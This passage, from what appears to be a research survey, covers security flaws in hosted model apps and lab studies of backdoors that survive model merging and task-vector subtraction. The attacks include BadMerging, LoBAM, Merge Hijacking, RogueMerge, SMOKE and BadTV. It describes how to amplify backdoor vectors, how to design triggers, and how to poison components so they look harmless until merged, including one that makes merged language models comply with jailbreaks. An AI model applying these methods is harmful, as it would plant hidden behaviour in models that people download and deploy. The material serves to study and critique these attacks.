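Hubs also run models for visitors. An uploader can combine a model with a web page and code to make an app, which Hugging Face calls a Space, and other people can use the model in their browsers. Huang puts the number of apps on Hugging Face at 1 million. An app has the main privacy drawback of MLaaS, since visitors' inputs go to someone else's computer. As with a download, the code that handles those inputs may come from a stranger.

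Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied the security of 972,546 public apps. Of these, 938,602 were on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate (a company that runs uploaded models in the cloud) and 8,604 on ModelScope. They examined how the three platforms work, then used automated tools to search the apps' code and container images (packages of the software an app needs) for signs of security problems.

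None of the platforms properly separates different users of the same app. Their requests may share a container and its temporary files, which the platforms don't clear between sessions, so a malicious user can compromise an app and attack later users. The group found no comparable weakness in the isolation between different apps.

Apps often keep logs of their activity, which can also expose users' inputs. Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public app, even though the site showed the button for viewing them only to the app's developers. On Replicate, only people who had a task's identifier could read its logs, and on ModelScope only administrators could. The researchers found 9,372 apps whose code wrote users' inputs to the log. Of these, 5,755 logged prompts for language models and 62 logged personal medical data. A medical researcher like the one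 in *BADTV* could therefore expose patients' details by entering them in an app to try a model before downloading it.

Several of the study's other large numbers are counts of warnings rather than confirmed faults. The group checked samples of two kinds of warning by hand.

| Automated finding | Flagged | Sample checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where a user's input might run as a command | 1,442 | 300 | 83 |
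| Apps that might write passwords or access keys to their logs | 936 | 500 | 94 |

If the samples are representative, there were about 400 genuine faults of the first kind and 176 of the second. The count of apps that log users' inputs may also be too high, because it relies on the same sort of code analysis. The study found that 139,475 apps, about 14%, used a version of Gradio, a library for building app interfaces, that had at least one known flaw that might let an attacker run code. That number shows how slowly developers update their apps, but an outdated version isn't always exploitable.

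Some apps were malicious by design. The group reported 27 with "backdoors". The term here means program code that could, for example, let an outsider run commands on the app's computer, rather than behaviour hidden in a model's weights. Another 43 apps contained software for mining cryptocurrency. One of these, on Replicate, offered to enlarge images while it mined on the same expensive processors. Replicate charges the user for computing, so visitors to the app would have paid for the mining. ModelScope charges the developer, as does Hugging Face by default, though Hugging Face also allows apps that charge the user.

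When a customer fine-tunes a model on Replicate, the platform creates a new app in the customer's account and copies the training app's source code into it. Gu and colleagues found 1,327 apps that had inherited code this way. Any malicious code in the training app would be copied too, even if the model's weights were clean.

Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems and paid the group $2,369 in bounties. The group didn't mention the readable logs when it wrote to app developers, because the platforms had not yet fixed that problem.

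### How well the app-store comparison holds

Hsu and colleagues use the app store partly as a warning, since people have downloaded backdoored apps from app stores too. Still, the main phone app stores have four protections that would matter for task vectors: the store reviews apps, requires developers to sign them, and can withdraw bad ones, and the phone isolates each app.

The large app stores review apps before listing them. Model hubs scan uploads for some kinds of malicious file, but anyone can publish a model without having its behaviour approved first. For hosted apps, ModelScope requires developers to start from its official container images, while Hugging Face accepts any image. Gu and colleagues recommend that platforms do more to vet apps.

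A phone checks a digital signature that ties each app and its updates to one developer. Developers can also sign models, but hub users often have only an account name to identify the developer. Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts, so a familiar name may belong to someone new. Gu and colleagues suggest restricting the reuse of important names, as the code-hosting site GitHub does.

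The comparison between task vectors and phone apps is weakest on sandboxing. A phone runs each app in a sandbox, which limits the app's access to other apps and their data. Adding two task vectors to a base model produces a single set of weights with no boundary between the two vectors, so a vector for reading house numbers can change how the model classifies satellite images. Weight disentanglement, the property that each vector affects only its own task, would have a similar effect to a sandbox, but it holds only approximately, and nothing prevents an uploader from deliberately breaking it.

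Even hosted apps, which run separately, are less restricted than phone apps. Hugging Face gives each embedded app up to 27 browser permissions by default, including access to the camera and microphone. Once a visitor has allowed one app to use the camera, another app can use it without asking. Gu and colleagues propose requiring each app to declare the permissions it needs and get the user's consent, as on a phone.

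An app store can remove an app from sale and, in serious cases, disable it on people's phones. A hub can delete a repository, but not the copies on users' computers or the models people have made from them. Removal is slow even when the hub runs the software itself. Gu and colleagues reported 27 backdoored apps, and the platforms had removed 8 of them by the time of the paper. Some of the 27 had been online for more than a year, and another account had already copied one of them.

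A user who learns of a bad vector can sometimes uninstall it. If the model is a plain sum, subtracting the same scaled vector restores what was there before:

(θ_pre + λτ) − λτ = θ_pre

Uninstalling differs from negation, which subtracts a vector that the user never added and so pushes the model away from the base. To uninstall a vector, the user must have kept it and recorded λ. Uninstalling is inexact if the user trained the model further after adding the vector, or merged the vector using a method such as TIES-Merging, which changes the vectors before combining them. Someone who downloaded a finished merge may not know that it contains the bad vector.

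## Laboratory experiments on poisoned models that are merged with clean ones

Merging often disables an ordinary backdoor, because the user scales down every vector before adding it. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 5%. Since 2024, however, several groups have designed backdoors that survive merging, often with success rates above 90% in their experiments.

### One upload and an unknown merge

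*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack designed for model merging, and most later studies keep its assumptions about the attacker. The attacker fine-tunes a public base model, hides a backdoor in it and publishes it as a good model for some task. A user then merges it with other people's models fine-tuned from the same base. The attacker knows the base model but not the other models, their number, the merging method or the scaling factors. The uploaded model must also do its advertised task well, or users won't choose it.

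People do build models this way. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese mathematics model whose makers merged community models from Hugging Face, chosen for their skill in Japanese and in mathematics. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged derivatives.

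In the experiments, the researchers act as both attacker and user. They train the poisoned model, usually train its clean partners as well, merge them all and put the trigger into the test inputs. The resulting success rate therefore measures how often the trigger works once someone has chosen the poisoned file, merged it at a typical scaling factor and deployed the result where the attacker can supply inputs. Such experiments can show that a merged model can carry a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, but not how often people download poisoned files or whether anyone has published one.

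### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, offer a convenient way to write down what the attacker adds. Fine-tune the base twice on the same task, once cleanly and once with the backdoor, and subtract the results:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

This difference is the backdoor vector. The poisoned task vector is τ_clean + v, and a merged model that includes it has the weights

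θ_merged = θ_pre + λ(τ_clean + v) + (the other models' scaled task vectors)

The user's scaling factor λ multiplies the backdoor vector v along with everything else. Task arithmetic commonly uses λ = 0.3, so the merged model gets three tenths of v. If the user averages six models instead, the merged model gets one sixth.

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a weakened backdoor may have no effect at all. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog with the trigger, the scores change with λ as follows:

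dog = 5 − 4λ  truck = 1 + 8λ

At λ = 1, the backdoor's target label, "truck", outscores the correct label, "dog", by 9 to 1. At λ = 0.3, "dog" leads by 3.8 to 3.4, and "truck" leads only if λ is above one third. Scaling down weakens ordinary tasks less, probably because the base model can already do them to some extent and a small update helps. The backdoor has to change an answer that the base model gets right.

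Zhang, Chi and colleagues observed this in CLIP. At λ = 1, the image encoder placed pictures with the trigger in a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As λ fell, the pictures moved back to positions that matched their actual content. The group then merged six ViT-B/32 models, including a backdoored model for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. BadNets, a standard attack that uses a fixed pattern, had a success rate of 100% before merging and 4.99% after merging with task arithmetic. Three other existing attacks also had success rates below 30% after merging. Merging raised average accuracy on the six tasks from 59% to 77%.

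Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which Arora and others also found that existing backdoors fail after merging, and proposed merging as a way to clean backdoored models. But this protection depends on λ, and the backdoor may return if a user chooses a value near 1.

### A trigger that works at every scaling factor

Since the attacker can't know λ, Zhang, Chi and colleagues looked for a trigger that works at both ends of the range. At λ = 0 the poisoned model contributes nothing, so the trigger has to work on a model the attacker hasn't changed. They searched for a small pattern that made the public base model predict the attacker's class. They then trained the poisoned model to respond to the same pattern, blending its image encodings with the base model's to simulate intermediate values of λ.

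The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-100 pictures after merging six models. The pattern covers 1% of each picture. In the middle column, the attacker uses the optimised pattern but the uploaded CIFAR-100 model is clean. RegMean sets the scaling from the models' internal activations, AdaMerging tunes a separate factor for each layer, and Surgery adds a correction module to AdaMerging.

| Merging method | BadNets | Optimised trigger, clean upload | BadMerging |
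|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 4.99% | 18.2% | 98.14% |
| TIES-Merging | 1.98% | 52.27% | 99.26% |
| RegMean | 1.2% | 42.17% | 96.71% |
| AdaMerging | 3.77% | 23.22% | 99.48% |
| Surgery | 1.26% | 11.47% | 99.15% |

The backdoor hardly affected accuracy on clean inputs, which averaged 76.39% with task arithmetic, compared with 76.51% when all six models were clean. The attack's success rate fell from 100% with two merged models to 92.52% with eight. However, task arithmetic used λ = 0.3 throughout this test, so the poisoned model's contribution didn't shrink as it would if a user averaged eight models.

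BadMerging can also attack a task that someone else's clean model supplies. In one experiment, the poisoned upload was again a CIFAR-100 model, but the target was "Acura RL", a class in a car-recognition task. The attacker needed only five photographs of that car and no knowledge of the other classes. The merged model classified between 89% and 96% of car pictures with the trigger as "Acura RL", depending on the merging method. A user who tests a downloaded model only on its advertised task would therefore not check the task under attack.

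### Weaknesses already in the base model

Pawlak and colleagues call a pattern found by searching the base model an "inherent" trigger. An "injected" trigger, such as a plain white square, works only because of the poisoned training. They found that inherent triggers could work even on merged models made entirely from clean components, while injected triggers had no effect on those models.

BadMerging uses inherent triggers, so its success rates don't measure the effect of the poisoned file alone. The middle column of the table gives a fairer baseline. With TIES-Merging, for example, the trigger already worked on 52% of pictures when every model was clean.

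In another test, Zhang, Chi and colleagues left the CIFAR-100 model out of the merge. Under task arithmetic, the trigger still worked on 96.44% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Adding a clean CIFAR-100 model lowered this to 18.2%, while adding the poisoned one raised it to 98.14%. Clean fine-tuning on those pictures seems to remove most of the vulnerability to the trigger, and the poisoned model seems to succeed largely because it leaves that vulnerability in place.

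This reading also fits the results of merging models that were all fine-tuned for the same task, which people sometimes do to improve accuracy. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one poisoned CIFAR-100 model with nine clean ones, BadMerging's success rate was only 27%. On ImageNet-100, another set of photographs in 100 classes, it was 84%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues had reported more than 90% in their same-task merges. The two groups used different target classes, which may explain part of the gap.

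Avoiding unknown uploads doesn't remove an inherent trigger, since anyone with the base weights can search for one. Backdoor vectors made with such triggers also resemble each other. On ImageNet-100, their average cosine similarity was 0.72, compared with 0.54 for ordinary task vectors trained on that dataset. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Because of this similarity, adding one attack's backdoor vector can strengthen another attack. A proposed defence uses the same similarity by subtracting a known backdoor vector.

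### Strengthening the backdoor vector

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can fine-tune the whole model. An attacker with less computing power would train a LoRA adapter, which changes the weights far less. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, found that BadMerging's success rate then fell from 98.56% to 57.33%. Their solution was to enlarge the backdoor vector before uploading the model:

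θ_upload = θ_clean + kv

After the user scales the task vector by λ, the merged model contains λkv. If k = 3 and λ = 0.3, this is 0.9v, which is close to the full backdoor, while the clean part of the task vector stays its usual size.

Yin and colleagues tested this on ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, by merging one poisoned model with five clean ones. Across three combinations of tasks, the attack's success rate was between 95% and 100% for averaging, task arithmetic and TIES-Merging. AdaMerging, which learns its own scaling factors, lowered it to between 71% and 90%. When eight models were merged with task arithmetic, the success rate was at least 92%. The main experiments measured attack success but not clean accuracy, so they don't show how the enlargement affects ordinary use.

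Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors into one "sparse backdoor vector", keeping only the weight changes that had the same sign in all of them. In the ten-model CIFAR-100 merge, this raised BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 97%. In a merge of six CIFAR-100 models, it raised BadNets' success rate from 0.25% to 100%, while clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Merging therefore doesn't reliably remove even a simple backdoor with a fixed pattern.

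The sparse vector is a sum rather than an average, so its magnitude may explain some of the gain. A control in the ten-model test kept the same number of randomly chosen weights and reached only 36%, which suggests that agreement in sign matters too. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues leave language models for future work.

In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor adapter for a language model once and merged it with many existing task adapters, without further training. They report that the merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful ability. The attacker does this first merge, and so can choose the scaling and test every file before publishing it. One training run can then produce many poisoned adapters, each with a real use. Liu and colleagues argue that people are more willing to try an adapter than a whole language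 model when the source is unknown.

Dilution becomes a problem again if the user merges the adapter with others. The preprint *LoRATK* (2024) describes a test that merged a poisoned coding adapter with a clean mathematics adapter. The backdoor worked 55% of the time, compared with 0% when both adapters were clean.

### Attacks on merged language models

Backdoor attacks designed for image encoders transfer poorly to language models. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three copies of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, match questions with answers and detect hate speech. The BadNets attack worked every time before merging but never afterwards. BadMerging failed even before merging, which they attribute to the attack's reliance on image-encoder features.

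LoBAM also failed at a moderate enlargement. At a larger one, it succeeded 100% of the time, but accuracy on hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%. The uploaded model also scored 0% on its own task, so anyone who tried it before merging would have rejected it.

Yuan and colleagues' own attack trains the backdoor on several kinds of text at once, so that it doesn't depend on one task. It then strengthens the backdoor vector, adds it to the base model and fine-tunes the result for the advertised task. The trigger was the rare word "MG", which was meant to make the model answer "merging". The success rate exceeded 90% on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merging methods. With task arithmetic on Llama, the rate was 100% for two to six merged tasks. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on paraphrases and by one point or less on the other two tasks.

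The attack's success rate depended on the trigger. It was 100% for a rare word, about 87% for a whole sentence and about 55% for an unusual character. The attack failed when the user gave the poisoned model a very small share of the merge, but a fifth was enough for it to work.

Yuan and colleagues also merged their poisoned model with public models made by others, including Nvidia's OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, and report that the backdoor survived. This is better evidence about real merges than a test in which all the models were trained in the same laboratory, although the researchers still chose the other models and did the merging themselves.

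A fixed one-word answer is easy for an attack to produce, but LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both performed poorly when Zhang, He and colleagues adapted them to attacks that require longer or more varied text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a small disturbance from merging can grow as the text continues.

The RogueMerge attack simulates many possible merges while training the poisoned model. In tests on more than 170 merged language models with six merging methods, it raised the success rate of backdoors from 20% to 100%. It also raised the success rate of jailbreaking, which uses specially written prompts to get round a model's safety training, from 20% to 80%. The jailbreaking attack needs no secret trigger because the poisoned vector makes the merged model more likely to comply with such prompts in general.

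These papers test older attacks in settings they were not designed for, so a low score for LoBAM on a language model is little evidence of how dangerous it is to CLIP users. Research on defences still uses the earlier attacks. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), for example, uses BadMerging and LoBAM as its two representative cases. All the attacks described so far assume that the user adds the poisoned vector, but the BadTV attack from Hsu and colleagues can also survive subtraction.

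### Components that look harmless until someone merges them

In the experiments above, the poisoned model usually has a working backdoor before merging, so a good enough test of the file could in principle find it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, built sets of models whose backdoor doesn't work until they are merged. When tested alone, each model responded to the trigger no more often than random guessing would predict. After merging, the attack's success rate was close to 100%.

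Wang and colleagues trained the components together. At each step, they trained every component to answer correctly when the trigger was present, and the merged model to give the attacker's answer. They tested image transformers, the text model BERT, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B on twelve datasets. They merged the models using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes. One pair combined a CIFAR-10 model with a model for handwritten digits. The backdoor also survived when the merge included clean models. For the image models and BERT, training took about five hours per pair of datasets on a machine with two graphics processors.

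A simple calculation shows how two harmless files could add up to a backdoor. Let m be the attacker's class's score minus the correct class's score on an input with the trigger, so the model answers correctly when m is negative. Suppose that m is −5 for the base and −1 for each component, and that it changes in proportion to the weights. Adding both task vectors at λ = 1 gives

m = −5 + 4 + 4 = 3

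and the attacker's class wins. Averaging the two components would give −1, which is still a correct answer. For the attack to survive averaging, as it did in the experiments, the components must exploit the network's non-linear response to its weights. Task arithmetic works well only when that non-linearity is small, so these models depend on exactly the behaviour that users of task arithmetic hope to avoid.

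The main practical obstacle is that the user has to merge the matching components. An attacker could publish them under different names for tasks that people often combine, but can't make anyone choose both. Chen and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle with SMOKE, an attack that needs only one malicious upload.

In SMOKE, the uploaded language model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After someone merges it with safe models that the attacker has never seen, the merged model answers such requests when the trigger is present. The attacker places the uploaded model's weights just inside the region where the model behaves safely, so that merging can push them out. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put the weights there by chance, so Chen and colleagues simulate difficult merges during training.

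These attacks limit what a hub can detect by checking files one at a time. Each of Wang and colleagues' components answered correctly even when tested with the trigger. Testing every combination isn't realistic either. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of sibling fine-tunes on Hugging Face, and that doesn't include larger merges or different scaling factors. Wang and colleagues therefore stress that the merged model itself needs to be checked, and only the person who makes the merge is sure to have it.

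## The BadTV experiments: a backdoor that survives both addition and subtraction

An attacker who publishes a poisoned model can't know whether a user will add its task vector or subtract it. The merging attacks described above assume that the user adds it. BadTV hides two backdoors in one vector, one for each operation, and Hsu and colleagues report success rates near 100% for both. Their evidence is strong for addition but much weaker for subtraction, because in several of the subtraction tests the model seems to have given the attacker's answer to every picture, with or without the trigger.

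Hsu and colleagues published the latest version at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, held from 15 to 19 November 2026 in The Hague, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* (2025). They call their work the first security analysis of task arithmetic from an attacker's perspective. This claim holds only in a narrow sense, since BadMerging had already attacked models combined by task arithmetic, though only by addition.

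### Why subtraction cancels an ordinary backdoor

Users subtract a task vector to remove an ability from a model. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) give the examples of stopping an image classifier from recognising faces or reading personal information in photographs. When they subtracted vectors for eight image tasks from a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, average accuracy on those tasks fell from 55.2% to 21.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs used as a control to check that the model kept its other abilities, fell only from 68.3% to 65.4%.

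Subtraction moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model, and so away from any ordinary backdoor in it. In the earlier example of a dog photograph with a trigger for "truck", adding the poisoned vector gave the scores

dog = 5 − 4λ  truck = 1 + 8λ

Subtracting the vector replaces λ with −λ, so the trigger makes the attacker's answer less likely. At λ = 0.8, "dog" scores 8.2 and "truck" scores −5.4.

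Hsu and colleagues first tried to train a single vector whose backdoor would work whether users added or subtracted it. The training loss didn't fall in five passes through CIFAR-10, and alternating between the two goals didn't help. They could train a separate vector for each operation, but the average of the two had no working backdoor. An attacker could publish both vectors, but users expect a single vector for both operations, so the pair would look suspicious.

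### Two backdoors with opposite signs

BadTV starts from two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. The attacker trains one to respond to a trigger b₁ and the other to respond to a different trigger b₂. Subtracting the base from each copy gives the task vectors τ_b1 and τ_b2, which the attacker combines as

τ̂ = α₁τ_b1 − α₂τ_b2

Here α₁ and α₂ are positive numbers that set the strength of each part. The attacker publishes θ_pre + τ̂ as an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the user recovers τ̂ by subtracting θ_pre.

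If the user adds the vector, the weights become

θ_pre + λτ̂ = θ_pre + λα₁τ_b1 − λα₂τ_b2

The first part has a plus sign, so b₁ works as it would in any poisoned model. If the user subtracts the vector instead, both signs change:

θ_pre − λτ̂ = θ_pre − λα₁τ_b1 + λα₂τ_b2

Now the second part has the plus sign, and b₂ works.

Neither backdoor survives both operations, so the attacker needs the trigger that matches what the user did, and an attacker who doesn't know would have to try both. By default, the two triggers lead to different classes. Using the same class for both would make the result more predictable for the attacker, but in Hsu and colleagues' tests this usually lowered the success rate.

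The minus sign in front of τ_b2 is also why the two parts need different training data. Let c be the weight changes that teach the advertised task, such as recognising traffic signs, and let v₁ and v₂ be the changes that add the two backdoors. If both copies learned from ordinary pictures as well as pictures with a trigger, then with α₁ = α₂ = 1 the combined vector would be roughly

(c + v₁) − (c + v₂) = v₁ − v₂

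The advertised ability would cancel out, and nobody would want the model. Hsu and colleagues therefore train the first copy on pictures with and without the trigger, and the second only on pictures with it, so that τ_b2 contains little of c. Real weight changes don't separate this neatly, but the same cancellation may explain why averaging two fully trained vectors failed.

### How unrelated the two parts have to be

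The two parts should also interfere with each other as little as possible. Hsu and colleagues take this idea from *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), in which Li, Zhang and colleagues asked when a user can both add and subtract a second task without damaging the first. Li's team made pairs of tasks from coloured handwritten digits, in which the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones.

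Colour could serve as a clue. In an "aligned" pair, red and green meant the same thing in both datasets, and in a "contradictory" pair they had opposite meanings. In an "irrelevant" pair, colour was informative in only one dataset. The table shows the model's accuracy on the first and second tasks at the best scaling factor for each purpose.

| Relation between the tasks | Keeping both tasks | Removing the second task |
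|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.83% and 88.40% | 95.02% and 50.34% |
| Aligned | 95.62% and 92.46% | 95.20% and 90.51% |
| Contradictory | 79.54% and 62.52% | 94.21% and 4.97% |

Only the irrelevant pair allowed both addition and subtraction. With the aligned pair, subtracting the second task would have damaged the first too, so the best option was to subtract nothing. Li and colleagues also proved conditions under which addition and subtraction work, but for a single-layer transformer and artificial two-class tasks. CLIP's image encoders are far deeper, so the proof supports BadTV's design only by analogy.

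To measure how related the two backdoors are, Hsu and colleagues gave the same pictures to both backdoored models. For each picture, they centred the models' two lists of class scores around zero and calculated the cosine similarity between them. The average over both parts' test data, the correlation ρ, was −0.0065, so by this measure the backdoors are almost unrelated.

Such a low value helps but isn't necessary. When both parts used the same type of attack on CIFAR-10 with different target classes, ρ was 0.23, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time under both addition and subtraction. The paper's formal guarantee doesn't explain the success either, because it assumes its conclusion. It considers only scaling factors at which both backdoors reach a chosen success rate, then concludes that both reach it.

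### The attacker, the user and the test conditions

The attacker in these experiments knows as little about the user's model as the attacker in the merging attacks, and also doesn't know whether the user will add or subtract the task vector. The attacker could be an outside uploader or the hub itself.

Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for checkpoints compatible with the language model T5-base and found 427. They added each checkpoint's task vector to their own fine-tuned models and kept the vector that gave the best results on held-out data. The chosen vectors raised average accuracy on four language tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%. A backdoored vector could pass the same selection, because the held-out data wouldn't contain the trigger.

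Hsu and colleagues tested three CLIP image encoders. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are transformers, and ConvNeXt Base is a convolutional network, an older type of image model. They attacked five datasets: digits (MNIST and SVHN), everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the standard setting, 5% of the training images contained a trigger, and the scaling factor was 0.3 or 0.8. In most experiments, the user's model already contained a task vector for another dataset.

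The same researchers trained the poisoned vectors, chose the user's other tasks, merged the vectors and put triggers into the test pictures. They didn't test on a live hub, so the success rates, like those in the merging experiments, don't show how often a real user would choose the poisoned model.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

BadTV combines backdoors, each of which can use an existing attack. BadNets pastes a small patch onto an image, and Blend mixes a faint pattern into all of it. Dynamic varies the trigger's position. Narcissus and Label Consistency keep the correct labels on poisoned images, so a check for mislabelled images would not find them. The sequential attack applies three kinds of trigger one after another.

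The table gives results for a single vector on the bare base model. In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is the attack success rate. The top row shows clean accuracy for an unpoisoned vector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, added | CIFAR-10, subtracted | GTSRB, added | GTSRB, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.72% | 10.94% | 99.32% | 8.89% |
| BadNets | 97.68% / 99.06% | 9.99% / 99.97% | 98.20% / 99.91% | 5.70% / 99.99% |
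| Blend | 97.71% / 100% | 10.29% / 100% | 98.94% / 100% | 1.96% / 98.16% |
| Dynamic | 98.36% / 100% | 10.00% / 100% | 99.66% / 100% | 0.48% / 100% |
| Narcissus | 97.24% / 99.39% | 11.07% / 100% | 97.33% / 86.91% | 3.99% / 100% |
| Label Consistency | 94.6% / 92.5% | 8.7% / 94.8% | 84.3% / 86.6% | 5.9% / 95.4% |
| Sequential | 97.89% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 98.78% / 100% | 2.91% / 84.38% |

Three further attacks had success rates above 99% in all four columns.

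These results are strong for addition. Someone who downloaded a BadNets or Blend version for CIFAR-10 would lose about one percentage point of accuracy compared with a clean vector, too little to notice. The trigger must also be causing the attacker's answer, because a model that gave that answer to every picture couldn't classify 98% of ordinary pictures correctly.

The attack fails in one case, Narcissus on MNIST, where it succeeded only about 10% of the time under both operations. That is no better than having no backdoor, since about a tenth of the digits belong to the target class anyway. Hsu and colleagues explain that Narcissus mainly targets colour pictures, and MNIST's are black and white.

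BadTV describes this as the only exception to success rates that nearly all exceed 98%, but the table has others. Label Consistency's success rate never reached 97%, and it lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs by 15 points, so a user comparing several traffic-sign models would probably reject that one. The claim that clean accuracy stays within two points of an unpoisoned vector therefore holds for most of the attacks but not for Label Consistency.

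The backdoor also worked on models that already contained a vector for another task. Hsu and colleagues added five versions of a poisoned traffic-sign vector to a model with a clean CIFAR-10 vector, and the trigger worked between 96.09% and 99.54% of the time. Accuracy was about 98% on traffic signs and 95% on CIFAR-10. With MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-100 as the existing task, the trigger's lowest success rate was 94.21%. The convolutional encoder was slightly more resistant than the two transformers, though most attacks still worked on it.

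BadTV was less reliable with aTLAS, a form of task arithmetic that learns its own scaling factors. Most attacks kept high success rates, but some fell to around 60%.

### Does the trigger still matter after subtraction?

A model whose accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen to 10% may be answering at random or giving the same answer every time. If it always gives the attacker's class, the attack success rate will be 100% even though the trigger has no effect. Ruling this out requires measuring how often the model gives the attacker's class on pictures without a trigger, which Hsu and colleagues don't report.

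The reported accuracy figures suggest that the model always gives the same answer. The table compares some of them with the exact score a model would get by putting every test picture in one class.

| Test set | Accuracy after subtraction | Score for always giving one answer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00% (Dynamic) | 10.00%, for any of the ten classes |
| GTSRB | 5.70% (BadNets) | 5.70%, for a class with 720 of the 12,630 pictures |
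| GTSRB | 0.48% (Dynamic) | 0.48%, for a class with 60 of the 12,630 pictures |
| MNIST with two classes | 50.74% | 50.74%, for "odd" (5,074 of the 10,000 digits) |

The last row assumes that the two classes are odd and even numbers, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. Its 50.74% accuracy matches the share of odd digits to two decimal places, though Hsu and colleagues describe it as the level of random guessing. One such match could be a coincidence, but four are hard to explain unless the models were predicting a single class for every input. Subtracting the clean traffic-sign vector didn't reduce the model to a single class, since it left 8.89% accuracy and no class makes up that much of the test set.

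BadTV's training method could easily produce such a collapse. The second copy of the model is trained only on pictures with the trigger, and in most of the attacks they all have the same label. It can reduce its loss by learning to give that label to everything, without learning to detect the trigger. The first part's ordinary training keeps the model accurate under addition, but under subtraction that part has a minus sign, and nothing counteracts the second part.

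Some of the other accuracies, such as Blend's 1.96% on traffic signs, don't match any single class, so the trigger may have had a real effect in those tests. Without the missing control, the size of that effect is unknown.

A model hijacking experiment provides better evidence that an attack can survive subtraction. In model hijacking, the attacker covertly trains a model to do a second task alongside the advertised one. Hsu and colleagues built a vector whose advertised task was classifying satellite images and whose hidden task was reading house numbers. After addition, the model got 94.46% of the satellite images and 97.19% of the house numbers right. After subtraction, it got 27.48% and 96.22%. A model that always gave the same answer would score at most about 20% on the house numbers, so in this case a specific hidden ability survived subtraction.

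Hijacking worked less well when the two tasks were alike. When the advertised task was reading handwritten digits and the hidden one was reading house numbers, the model still read 92.51% of the handwritten digits correctly after subtraction. A user trying to remove that ability would see that the subtraction had failed and would probably discard the vector.

### Analogy, further training and quantisation

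For task analogy, Hsu and colleagues repeated an example from the original work on task arithmetic. A user wants a model that recognises sketches of lions but has few such sketches, so the user combines three other vectors:

τ(lion sketches) ≈ τ(dog sketches) + τ(lion photos) − τ(dog photos)

The attacker supplied the vector for lion photos. The analogy raised accuracy on lion sketches from 68.75% to 81.25%, and the trigger worked 93.32% of the time. This result is more worrying than the ones for subtraction because the user gets a model that is both useful and backdoored. But it is a single example with 64 pictures per category, so the two accuracies correspond to 44 and 52 correct answers. The user also adds the poisoned vector in this example, and Hsu and colleagues don't report an analogy in which the attacker supplied the subtracted vector, the one for dog photos.

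Users often train a merged model further or compress it before using it, but neither removed the backdoor when Hsu and colleagues tested them on a model that combined a poisoned traffic-sign vector with a clean CIFAR-10 vector. Before either step, the trigger worked 98.86% of the time. Further training on 3–10% of the clean data, changing either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, lowered the success rate to between 92.19% and 95.43%, while accuracy on traffic signs stayed at about 99% in nearly every run. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 left the success rate at 99.48%, and they report that it also stayed high with 8-bit weights.

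### Five language models

The language-model tests used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-4-14B, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to classify text in five datasets: two of film reviews by sentiment, and one each for emotion in messages, hate speech on Twitter, and good and bad chatbot replies. Each model had also been trained to follow general instructions, which served as the user's existing task. The triggers were two meaningless strings at the ends of sentences, one for addition and one for subtraction.

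With triggers in 10% of the training texts, the success rate was between 92.5% and 99.9% for every model, dataset and operation. Thirteen of the 50 rates did not exceed 95%, although Hsu and colleagues write that nearly all of them do. With triggers in only 1% of the texts, the rate for addition fell as low as 80.2%, for DeepSeek on the emotion dataset.

These percentages start from a higher baseline than those for images. Hsu and colleagues count every test input that the model assigns to the target class, including inputs that belong there. About half of the film reviews are negative, so even a perfect model with no backdoor would put about 50% of them in the target class. The addition results still show a backdoor, since clean accuracy on film reviews was around 90%.

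The subtraction results for text have the same problem as those for images. On the emotion dataset, where the attacker's class was "joy", accuracy after subtraction was 34.7% for both Phi-4 and Mistral. Always answering "joy" would give 34.75%, because 695 of the 2,000 messages in the standard test set have that label. Random guessing among the six emotions would give about 17%.

In all five tasks, the model chooses from a short list of labels. An attacker might want a language model to write insecure code or abusive text, but BadTV hasn't made one do so.

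### What a surviving backdoor costs someone who subtracts a task

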